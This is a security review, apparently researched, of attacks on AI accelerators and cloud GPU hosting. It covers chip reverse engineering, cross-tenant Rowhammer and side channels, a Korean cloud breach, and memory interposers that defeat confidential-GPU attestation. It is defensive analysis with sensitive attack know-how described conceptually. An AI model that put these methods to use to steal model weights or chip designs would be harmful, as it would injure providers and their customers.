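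Hettwer and colleagues tried to recover a cipher key from a Zynq UltraScale+ on a ZCU102, the board used in AmpereBleed. They removed the chip's metal cap, but the signal directly above the silicon was very poor. A probe over a small capacitor on the chip's package worked much better. The cipher also made the attack harder because it encrypts a counter. Most steps of the counter change only its last byte, so the first round of the cipher reveals only one of the key's 32 bytes. The attacker has to follow the calculation through five rounds to get the rest.

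The researchers did not recover the whole key, even though they averaged 250 recordings for each input and used a timing signal that a real attacker would not have. This is fairly good evidence that UltraScale+, the chip generation also used in Amazon's F1 machines, resists this kind of attack when designers use both protections. Many products still use older FPGAs, for which Starbleed is the easier attack.

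A decrypted bitstream is in one way more useful to a thief than a chip layout, because the thief can load it onto another FPGA of the same model and have a working copy within minutes, without a factory.

### Removing a chip's layers

The circuits of a GPU or TPU are fixed in silicon, so there is no bitstream to decrypt. The transistors lie under more than a dozen layers of metal wiring. To see them, a laboratory removes the package, then polishes or etches away one thin layer at a time and photographs each exposed surface with an electron microscope. Software joins the photographs, follows the wires from layer to layer and recognises common arrangements of transistors. Commercial laboratories regularly do this on small areas of a chip, often to look for patent infringement.

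Electron microscopes can resolve features of a few nanometres, which is fine enough for the wiring of a leading chip. Keeping the surface flat while removing each layer is harder. The largest AI chips are made of pieces of silicon, called dies, that are about 28 millimetres on a side, and their thinnest layers are some tens of nanometres thick. Removing one evenly over a whole die is like levelling a football pitch to within a fifth of a millimetre, and the laboratory must repeat this for every layer. If it polishes too far in one corner, it destroys wiring it has not yet photographed.

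An attacker who ruins a chip can buy another if they have enough money. *TechSpot* cites an analyst's estimate that NVIDIA's GB200 costs about $53,000. At that price, ruining 20 chips would cost about $1 million, which is the entire budget of an attacker at RAND's level OC3 but a tenth of the budget at OC4.

### Imaging with X-rays

X-rays can pass through all the layers at once. In ptychography, the most detailed method, a narrow beam illuminates many overlapping spots on the sample. A computer then forms the image, without lenses, by finding the one picture that fits all the scattering patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

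In 2019, researchers from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute and the University of Southern California imaged a chip of the 16-nanometre generation at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Their version of the method keeps the chip flat, so they could survey a large area and zoom in on one part without cutting it out. They compared the images with the layout files used to make the chip. Resolution in this range was too coarse for the smallest transistors, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*.

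In 2024 the Swiss institute reached a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation, a record that the Swiss government's *New X-ray world record* attributes to shorter exposures and a better algorithm. The researchers recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second, each in effect a cube 4 nanometres wide. At that rate, their 40 hours of data collection would have covered about two billion cubes, or 130 cubic micrometres, which is a block about 5 micrometres on a side. Advanced chips contain more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a block that size would hold a few thousand, compared with 208 billion in the B200.

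### How long would a whole die take?

The time needed to image a die depends on how much of it the attacker covers and how fast. If an electron microscope had to photograph 20 layers of an 800-square-millimetre die, with one point every 4 nanometres, each layer would have 50 trillion points. An X-ray image of the same die to a depth of 5 micrometres would have about 6 × 10¹⁶ cubes, each 4 nanometres wide.

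| Method | Assumed speed | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with one beam | 10 million points a second | About 3 years |
| Electron microscope with dozens of beams | 1 billion points a second | About 12 days |
| X-rays at the 2024 speed | 14,000 cubes a second | About 140,000 years |
| X-rays 40 times faster | 560,000 cubes a second | About 3,500 years |
| The same, for 5% of the die | 560,000 cubes a second | About 180 years |

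The faster X-ray figures come from Fattaruso. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that a stronger beam could in theory shorten the 40 hours to one. The 5% is the estimated share of circuitry that is unique, since an attacker needs to image only one of the many copies of a GPU's main processor. The true share could be several times larger or smaller.

These figures leave out the work of preparing specimens, which for electron microscopes would probably take much longer than the 12 days. Even so, of the two methods, only electron microscopy could plausibly cover a frontier die today, and a state or a large company could afford it. X-rays are more useful for examining a small area, such as where a chip stores its keys.

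X-ray imaging can also require damaging the chip, even though it is called "non-destructive." The sharpest images require a sample thin enough for the beam to pass through from many angles, so a laboratory first has to cut a tiny piece out of the chip. This damage matters little to someone who can buy another chip, but it would matter to a thief with a single stolen TPU.

### Why the layout is not the whole design

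Layer images give an attacker a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The RTL code engineers wrote to generate those gates is much easier to understand. One line might multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. Design software turns that line into thousands of gates, merges some of them with gates from other lines, and discards the names and comments the engineers wrote. Different RTL can produce the same gates, so an attacker can't recover the original text. They can write new RTL that does the same thing, but first they have to work out what each group of gates is for.

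If the software misread one transistor in a million on a B200, the netlist would contain about 208,000 errors, and a single wrong connection can stop a simulated circuit from working. NVIDIA's engineers have tests that show what every part should do, but the thief has only the finished chip to compare the netlist with.

A layout also doesn't show why the designers made their choices. It shows the size of a cache but not the simulations of larger and smaller ones, so a rival that wanted to change the design would have to repeat much of that work. The layout doesn't describe the factory process either. Chemical analysis can identify many of a chip's materials, but a rival would still lack most of what it needs to manufacture the shapes in the photographs.

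A partial layout can still be useful. Even a fairly coarse photograph of a die shows how its designers divided the area between arithmetic, caches and links, and how many copies of each block they included. Sharper images of a small area might reveal a permanent start-up program or show where to aim a laser to cause a fault. Getting this information costs much less than making a full copy, and is probably what most owners with a laboratory would try to do.

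### Which accelerators can an outsider get hold of?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are sold new and second-hand. US export rules restrict which of them Chinese companies can buy, but reverse engineering takes a handful of chips, far fewer than training a large model does.

Google's large TPUs have become easier to obtain in 2026. In April, Google's chief executive announced that the company would begin delivering them to "a select group of customers" (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). By October, Google was supplying TPU systems to customers' data centres and to other providers (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Oracle, one of those providers, expects to start installing them in 2027 (凤凰网, *谷歌，盘后暴跌*, 2026).

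The largest known buyer is the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) describes an agreement for up to a million Ironwood TPUs, of which Anthropic rents 600,000 through Google's cloud. Anthropic buys the other 400,000 from Broadcom as finished racks, worth an estimated $10 billion, or about $25,000 per chip.

Amazon also plans to ship complete Trainium systems to customers' own data centres from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon is already testing the chips in data centres it does not operate.

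| Accelerator | Available outside its designer's data centres? | Estimated price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Yes, on general sale | About $53,000 (GB200) |
| Google TPUs | Yes, since 2026, to selected customers and providers | About $25,000 (Ironwood, including its share of the rack) |
| Amazon Trainium | In tests now, on sale from late 2027 | $20,000 to $25,000 (Trainium3) |

An ordinary buyer still can't order a single TPU. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* calls the market outside Google's cloud relatively concentrated, and Google can presumably use its contracts to restrict what customers do with the hardware. But more companies and workers now handle the chips, including data-centre operators, carriers and repair staff. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's 400,000 chips failed each year, 400 would need replacing annually, and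 someone would have to track each one that left the building.

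## How can cloud providers keep tenants apart?

A co-tenant attack can start only when the attacker's program runs on the same hardware as the victim's. Customers don't normally choose their physical machine, and a large cloud has many thousands of them. On at least one service, though, whether an attacker reached the victim's machine depended mostly on how many programs the attacker started.

### Getting onto the victim's machine

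In *Everywhere All at Once* (ASPLOS 2024), Zhao, Morrison and colleagues measured how often an attacker could share a physical machine with a victim on Google Cloud Run. This service starts copies of a customer's small program, called a function, as requests arrive. The researchers found ways to recognise a machine from inside a function, so they could tell when two accounts were sharing one. In three Google data centres, the attacking account always shared a machine with at least one copy of the victim's function. It shared machines with between 61% and 100% of the copies.

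The researchers did this by learning how Google places functions. Cloud Run usually put an account's functions on the same group of machines, but it used other machines too when the account kept asking for many copies. An attacker could spread across a data centre by making such requests.

Those functions ran on ordinary processors, and nobody appears to have published similar measurements for shared GPUs. A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose a provider has *N* shared GPUs, the victim uses *v* of them, and the attacker's programs land at random on *a* of them:

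chance of sharing at least one GPU ≈ 1 − (1 − a/N)ᵛ

In a cloud with 1,000 GPUs, an attacker who uses 100 of them has about a 65% chance of sharing at least one with a victim who uses ten, but only a 10% chance if the victim uses one. The provider can lower the odds by always running an account's jobs on GPUs the account has used before. If this confines the attacker to five GPUs, the chance of sharing one with the victim who uses ten falls to about 5%.

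However, an attacker with 20 accounts would be back at nearly 100 GPUs. The policy therefore depends on how carefully the provider checks new customers. It also wastes some capacity, because a customer may be barred from a GPU that has room for their job.

Placement rules do little to stop an attacker who will take any tenant's data. An attacker who rents one-eighth of a card may share it with seven other tenants, and can move to another card if none of them has data worth stealing.

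### Whole devices and partitions

The surest way to prevent attacks between tenants on one chip is to rent the whole chip to one customer at a time. This removes the neighbour whose power, memory or caches an attacker would exploit. But it leaves hardware idle and raises costs, because eight customers who each need an eighth of a card would use eight cards instead of one. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that renting out whole chips conflicts with the business of smaller cloud companies that sell shared GPU time by the hour.

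Customers who rent whole GPUs may still share links and power supplies inside the server. They can avoid sharing the links by renting the entire server, which they often need anyway for the largest models. Firmware flaws are another problem. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (March 2025) warned of one in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper systems, the generation that includes the H100. A tenant with ordinary access to a GPU could exploit it to put the system out of service.

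Hardware partitions such as MIG waste less. MIG can divide an A100 with 40 GB of memory into seven instances with 5 GB and 14 processors each, which leaves 5 GB and 10 of the chip's 108 processors unused. Tenants still share the chip's power and its link to the server.

MIG might also help against Rowhammer. If each instance has its own memory controllers, neighbouring memory rows should belong to the same tenant, so an attacker would flip bits mainly in their own data. Nobody has tested this, and a flipped bit in a page table could still matter if the driver trusted the corrupted entry.

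Virtual GPUs on cheaper cards often take turns on the same processors and divide the memory by address, so two customers' data may be in neighbouring rows. A provider could in principle leave unused rows between them. *Siloz* (Loughlin et al., 2023) describes a similar defence for ordinary server memory. It places each virtual machine in its own block of rows, and circuitry between the blocks largely stops Rowhammer from crossing. Performance changed by no more than about half a percent. A GPU version would probably need help from NVIDIA, which doesn't publish how addresses map to rows.

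Partitions also rely on software. GCVE, a database of known vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software that let unprivileged users perform privileged operations on the host. A tenant could have used it without causing any bit flips. The flaw affected versions released up to April 2024. In August 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency recorded no known exploitation.

### What error correction costs

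On a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, ECC takes up 3 GB, or 6.25%. Programs also slow down, because the GPU has to fetch the check bits from the same memory chips as the data. If every job slowed down by the full 10%, a provider would need about 11% more cards to do the same work.

The main data-centre GPUs use HBM, which has separate space for check bits, so ECC doesn't reduce the memory available to customers. A provider therefore has a reason to turn ECC off only on GDDR cards, where it does use up capacity, even though those cards need it most.

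A customer may be unable to correct that choice. The cloud provider that rented Lin and colleagues three of their cards offered no ECC option, so its customers could have followed NVIDIA's advice only by renting elsewhere.

### NVIDIA's advice and the researchers' reply

According to *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (Nussbacher, 2025), NVIDIA published its first notice about Rowhammer on GPUs on 9 July 2025. In response to GPUHammer, the company urged customers to turn on ECC. It wrote that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (quoted in The Hacker News).

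TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the workstation and data-centre GPUs, from seven product families, that the advice covered. Some Hopper and Blackwell cards also have always-on ECC inside the memory chips. Administrators can check the ECC setting on other cards through the server's processor or its separate management controller. CISO2CISO reported that NVIDIA recommended professional and data-centre cards over consumer ones for customers who need more assurance.

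GPUThor made that advice out of date. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS about the attack on 29 April 2026, and kept the findings private until late August at NVIDIA's request. NVIDIA then issued new guidance, Security Notice 5873. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised it for the institutions that run its machines.

| Source | Error correction | Other advice |
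|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, July 2025 | Turn it on to prevent Rowhammer | Use professional or data-centre cards where assurance matters |
| NVIDIA, August 2026 | Turn it on, but don't treat it as complete protection | Turn on and verify the IOMMU; monitor errors; review how tenants share GPUs |
| GPUThor's researchers | An insecure defence on its own | Don't share a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust each other |

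NVIDIA and the researchers now agree that ECC is not enough by itself. They differ mainly on sharing, which NVIDIA asks providers to review and the researchers tell them to stop. The stricter advice seems right for the four GDDR6 workstation cards that the researchers attacked, because a determined tenant could take over an A6000 even with every recommended setting switched on. That advice is harder to justify for HBM cards, because nobody has produced a bit flip on one. The leaks between partitions are a better reason to avoid sharing HBM cards.

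NVIDIA also states that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the GPU to the host. That claim is mostly fair for a customer in a virtual machine, since no published GPU attack has got through the IOMMU into another virtual machine's memory. Providers that pass a GPU through to a virtual machine have to use the IOMMU anyway, because without it the customer could use the GPU to read the whole server's memory.

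The claim is weaker for containers, because GPUBreach got past the IOMMU and took over the operating system that containers share. A container server's administrator might also have left the IOMMU off, because containers work without it. Turning it on adds an address lookup to transfers between the GPU and main memory. This usually adds little delay to large transfers and more when there are many small ones.

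OSG advised its members to start with shared GPUs that use GDDR6 and accept any program a user submits. Its own pool had included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use that memory, although NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November, which would let people use the attack even if they could not have developed it.

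### Watching for an attack

ECC can also help cloud providers detect attacks. When it repairs a flipped bit, the GPU counts the repair and the program continues. Healthy memory needs very few repairs. With ECC off, the researchers found about 1,080 flips for every double flip on the A6000 and about 310 on the A5000. If the ratios are similar with ECC on, an attacker would cause hundreds of repairs, possibly a thousand, for each error that ECC can't repair.

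An attacker needs days to find usable flips, which would also give the provider plenty of time to notice. An alarm triggered only by an unrepairable error would come too late, because the takeover is almost instant. The Next Web reported that the GPUThor team advises treating a sudden rise in repairs as an attack in progress.

An attacker who only wants to crash GPUs is harder to stop in time. Lin and colleagues estimate that an A5000 with ECC would have an unrepairable error about every 20 minutes under attack, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. If the attacker returned each time, the card would be out of service about half the time. The damage can also become permanent, because an Ampere card qualifies for replacement after 512 such errors, even if no bank reaches its limit of nine. A provider that removed the tenant after the first error would lose only a few minutes' work.

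It is hard to tell which tenant to remove from a shared card. Error counters record where an error happened, but the attacker may have caused it in another tenant's memory. Memory also fails without an attack. To find the source, the provider can move the tenants to separate cards and see whether the errors follow one of them. But a suspect who is removed may return within an hour by opening another account with a stolen credit card.

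The same counters can help the attacker. Any ordinary program on an NVIDIA GPU can read the number of repaired errors, as Lin and colleagues note, so an attacker can tell that an attempt flipped a bit even though ECC repaired it. Providers could hide the counter from tenants with little effect on most customers.

### Hiding power meters and performance counters

Restricting readings from power meters and performance counters is a harder choice, because they help customers find faults, tune programs and save energy as well as helping attackers. A provider can still collect the readings for its own use and show each customer only an estimate for that customer's share of the chip.

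Updating the power readings less often would not help much against an attacker who makes the victim's model repeat the same work, as in the attack that inferred a user's age. One reading averaged over a minute is as useful to the attacker as 60 readings averaged over a second each. Rounding to the nearest 50 watts would hide small differences better, but it can still reveal them, because natural variation can push readings over the rounding threshold more often when the true power is slightly higher.

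Some attacks, such as NVBleed on linked GPUs, work almost as well using timing alone. Providers can't reliably hide time from a customer's program, since it can usually build its own clock, for example by counting in a loop. Closing timing leaks takes separate hardware or a schedule that doesn't depend on what other tenants are doing, and both leave capacity unused.

### Memory that counts row openings

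The newest version of the DDR5 standard for server memory includes per-row activation counting, a more thorough defence than targeted refresh. Each row has a counter, and opening the row adds one to it. When a count reaches a limit, the memory chip signals the controller to pause so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. Decoy rows don't help the attacker, because the chip counts how often each row is opened.

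The limit on row openings must be well below the 8,500 that flipped the weakest cells on an A6000. An attacker opening a row every 47 nanoseconds would reach a limit of 1,000 in about 47 microseconds. The counters take up little space, but updating them makes each row slower to close, so even customers who are not under attack lose some performance.

The pauses can also leak information. *When Mitigations Backfire* (Woo et al., 2025) showed that a program could time the pauses to learn how often another program opened certain rows, and could recover AES keys from software vulnerable to this kind of observation. The paper proposed pausing at fixed intervals, whatever the programs are doing. In its simulations, this closed the leak and slowed programs by 3.4%.

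Activation counting and ECC that repairs several bit flips at once cannot be added to cards already in use. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers in effect told NVIDIA's customers to wait for new hardware that has one or the other. It also reports that the researchers found no flips in GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6, and that a repair feature in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs slows the attack but does not stop it. Providers typically use GPUs for several years, so they will probably still offer GDDR6 cards long after better memory is available.

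### Clearing a device for the next customer

Before a provider gives a device to a new tenant, it should erase the memory, reset the chip and check the firmware. Overwriting an H100's 80 GB of memory takes less than a tenth of a second, because the chip can write about 3 terabytes a second. A full restart and a firmware check take minutes, which matters when customers rent by the second but not when they rent by the month.

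The small, fast memories next to the arithmetic units need clearing as well. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf found that several makers' GPUs, though not NVIDIA's, left data there when one program finished and another began. On an AMD desktop card, a second program could collect about 181 MB of leftovers for each question a user asked a seven-billion-parameter language model, which was enough to reconstruct the answer. The programs took turns on the GPU within one session, so clearing the memories only between rentals would have been too late.

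Changes to a server's firmware can persist from one rental to the next. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller and returned it. When the researchers rented the same server again, the change was still there. An attacker could have left harmful code there instead. Bare-metal machines need the most careful checks because their customers have the most direct access to the hardware.

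Erasing an FPGA does not undo the ageing of its transistors. A provider could leave each chip idle until the effect fades, but an FPGA left idle for 100 hours after every 200-hour rental would earn nothing for a third of the time. Assigning chips to customers at random from a large pool would be cheaper, and would make it harder for an attacker to get a particular chip.

### Scanning FPGA designs

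A provider that put two tenants on one FPGA could inspect their designs before loading them. On Amazon's FPGA machines, for example, customers submit a nearly finished design and Amazon generates the final file. A scanner can reject circuits that loop back on themselves, which have few legitimate uses and can act as voltage sensors or suddenly drain the power supply. It can also look for long delay chains and signals that arrive too late for the clock.

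Scanning works best against circuits with an unusual shape. In *Stealthy Logic Misuse for Power Analysis Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Gnad, Meyers and colleagues (2021) used ordinary-looking arithmetic logic as a sensor and recovered an AES key with it. Most FPGA customers rent the chip to do arithmetic, so a scanner can't simply reject arithmetic circuits. Checking that every signal has enough time to settle at the real clock speed would catch some of these designs, but it would also reject some harmless ones, and a tenant who can change the clock later could avoid the check.

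Scanning also requires customers to trust the provider with their designs. A company that rents an FPGA to run a secret circuit may not want anyone to read the design, and a scanner can't inspect a file it can't decrypt. Renting out whole FPGAs avoids most of these problems, which may be one reason the large clouds still do this.

### The NHN Cloud breach

Attackers have already crossed the boundary between cloud customers by exploiting GPU software. NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. About 200 institutions and companies use the center, and NHN Cloud added NVIDIA B300 GPUs there in August 2026, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

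NHN Cloud told customers in a notice dated 6 December that an outsider had gained access and installed malware. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중* (이, 2026) reports that the first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November and that the attacker exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver to break into a container. NHN Cloud later found that some customers' virtual machines on a breached hypervisor had communicated with outside servers.

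NHN Cloud confirmed the breach on 5 December, six days after the first attempt. *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026) reported that the intrusion had by then spread from Gwangju to a second data centre in Pangyo. There the attackers reached the payment service NHN Payco and took information on about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants, including names, phone numbers, bank account numbers and some national identity numbers.

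The published accounts don't explain how the attacker got from a container to a hypervisor, or whether they began as a paying customer. A driver flaw would normally give control of the operating system the driver runs in, so the attacker probably needed another step to reach the hypervisor. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that NHN Cloud disabled part of a compromised management tool and cancelled access rights that it believed had leaked. Stolen access rights could also explain how the intrusion reached another city.

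NHN Cloud has not named the flaw. NVIDIA had disclosed five serious driver vulnerabilities on 30 September, but ThreatRoundup says it is unknown whether the attacker used any of them. If so, NHN Cloud had two months before the attack to install the fix. Such flaws are common. In May 2026, OSG had warned of another group of vulnerabilities, some of which could let a user gain higher privileges.

Low spending may not be to blame. NHN Cloud's security spending rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, from about 6.4 to 6.5 billion won. 차 found that it fell from 4.5% to 3.01% of revenue, but revenue grew by more than half over the same period. NHN Cloud's two main Korean competitors spent a smaller share, 2.61% and 1.66%. NHN Cloud was the only one of the three to reduce its security staff, though only from 38.8 to 37.8 full-time positions.

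Nothing in these accounts suggests a physical attack. Prompt driver updates and separate credentials for each data centre are likely to prevent more thefts than shielding tenants from each other's power use. Customers can reduce their losses by storing encryption keys separately from the data. NHN Payco said it had encrypted the most important information and that the breach did not affect the keys, according to *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (The Korea Times, 2026).

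## How can providers protect hardware and chip designs from people with physical access?

Providers can encrypt customers' data as it travels between chips, and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported this since the H100. But these GPUs depend on server processors, and researchers have broken those processors' protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD don't count vulnerability to such physical attacks as a flaw, so providers still need locks, sensors and trustworthy staff. A chip's design needs separate protection in the offices and factories where people work on it.

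### How a confidential GPU starts up

Confidential computing is meant to hide a customer's work even from the provider's administrators and technicians. To do this with an NVIDIA GPU, the server also needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, which encrypt a virtual machine's memory and block the hypervisor from accessing it. The provider then assigns the whole GPU to that virtual machine.

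NVIDIA publishes few details of the rest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how it happens on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses, tiny switches that can be set only once. A certificate signed by NVIDIA identifies the chip as genuine.
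2. At start-up, the GPU's control processors check the signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU also measures the firmware by calculating its hash, and combines the result with its fused secret to make the key that will sign its attestation report.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, so that different channels and directions of travel have different keys.
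4. The GPU blocks the host's access to its protected memory and most of its control registers.
5. The customer's software checks the GPU's certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements in the signed report with NVIDIA's reference values.
6. If everything matches, the customer can send the model and data. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt what they send each other and leave it in a shared part of main memory for the other side to collect. A counter makes identical data look different each time, and a repeated old message fails the check.

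Gu and colleagues tested the fourth step by trying to read about 4.2 million register positions from the host. With confidential mode on, only 1,042 positions returned anything other than zero or an error, compared with about 8% of all positions when it was off. NVIDIA has not explained what those 1,042 do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

The team also found that the GPU left some information about its commands unencrypted. A malicious host could not read the commands' contents, but it could track which ones had run and perhaps repeat or skip some.

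According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confidential mode turns off a debugging port and the performance counters that several attacks between tenants rely on. It doesn't stop the chip from giving off radiation, so a technician could still measure that radiation by holding a probe over the chip.

### When a repair looks like tampering

A memory repair on some Hopper GPUs showed that attestation covers a chip's physical configuration as well as its firmware. When a section of the HBM is faulty, NVIDIA's diagnostic software can permanently disable it by setting fuses, so the owner doesn't have to return the card. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change. NVIDIA warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 might reject it because they did not recognise the new values.

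NVIDIA stressed that these failures were not a security problem and told customers to update the driver. Until customers updated it, a repaired card and a tampered one could produce the same error message. Customers who see many false alarms may also start to ignore real ones.

The GPU can measure only its own state, so a probe beside the chip or a device attached to the server's main memory would not change any of the measured values.

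### Which memory is encrypted?

All the chips below encrypt their traffic with the server's processor, but they differ in how they protect the rest.

| GPU | NVLink traffic between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and other Hopper GPUs | Unencrypted when eight GPUs work together | HBM, unencrypted |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | HBM, sources disagree |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Not applicable: one GPU per virtual machine | GDDR7, encrypted |
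| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected across the rack | HBM, "protected", but NVIDIA does not say whether it is encrypted |

Sources disagree on whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that NVIDIA introduced HBM encryption with the B100, a Blackwell chip. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs store weights unencrypted in HBM and only restrict who can read them, because encrypting the memory would slow every access too much. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. This makes the *CloakLM* account more likely, though an omission is weak evidence.

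Encryption matters more for the RTX PRO 6000, because GDDR7 is easier to probe than HBM. Gu and colleagues note that opening a GPU's package to probe its HBM would have a high chance of destroying the chip, and that NVIDIA's confidential computing isn't designed to stop such an attack.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain for the Vera Rubin platform that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. A large model could then run across a whole rack without leaving that domain.

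Encryption no longer slows language models much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of about 1–3% on well-configured B200s. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13% because the GPUs encrypted much more traffic between them. Poor settings slowed a model on one GPU by more than 35%. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, so programs that sent many small commands slowed the most.

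Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in low figures. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports similar losses of 1–7.5% on the B300, though NVIDIA has an interest in low figures too.

### Spying on the server's memory

A model normally passes through the server's main memory on its way to the GPU. This memory is much easier to reach than HBM because it comes in modules that plug into slots. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. In 2025, two groups of researchers used interposers to break the protection of Intel and AMD processors.

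| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The attestation key for Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX; a signing key from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP |

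The Battering RAM attack makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor allows. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, and KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They work because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. An attacker can't read that result directly but can recognise it when it appears again.

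This is enough to reveal a key. A signing program often splits its secret key into small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table. If each piece is four bits long, the table has 16 entries. An attacker who has learned what each encrypted entry looks like can tell which one the program fetches, and so learns four bits of the key. Recovering a 256-bit key takes 64 such observations.

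SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer built from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the DDR5 memory of newer servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In RAND's terms, the new price lowers the budget needed for the attack from OC3 to OC1, the level of a hobbyist. The attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A dishonest administrator may have both this control and physical access, while a cleaner or a visiting repair worker probably has only physical access.

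### How the attack fooled GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to sign a false statement that an ordinary machine was a protected virtual machine. They then presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The customer's checks passed, although the language-model service ran with no protection.

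The GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU exists and runs approved firmware. The customer relies on the virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work, and a fake virtual machine can give false confirmation. So a secure GPU doesn't help much if the processor beside it can't be trusted.

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such attacks, citing its 2021 paper. It did not plan to list them in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said its position had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, for the same reason.

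NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with the results because Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection from interposers, including those on DDR memory, among the goals of its confidential computing. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect main memory, and both exclude these attacks. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could expect protection that none of the three companies provides.

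Intel and AMD stated the limits of their products, but customers buy confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the provider. The provider's staff are also best placed to install an interposer.

### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

Newer Intel server processors have a setting that checks memory for tampering, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The setting wouldn't stop an interposer that only reads data as it passes to and from memory. To stop that, the processor would have to encrypt the same data differently each time, as Intel's older SGX for personal computers did. Intel gave this up so that it could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

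*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated an interposer that makes DDR5 memory ignore some of the processor's writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor doesn't detect that it is out of date. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX, and could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP.

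A provider could have noticed earlier DDR5 interposers because they needed bulky equipment and a slower memory speed. DDRop's board is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Like TEE.fail, it requires control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Some recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can read a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation report. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. AMD has assigned a CVE number to *SKYFALL* but not to interposer attacks.

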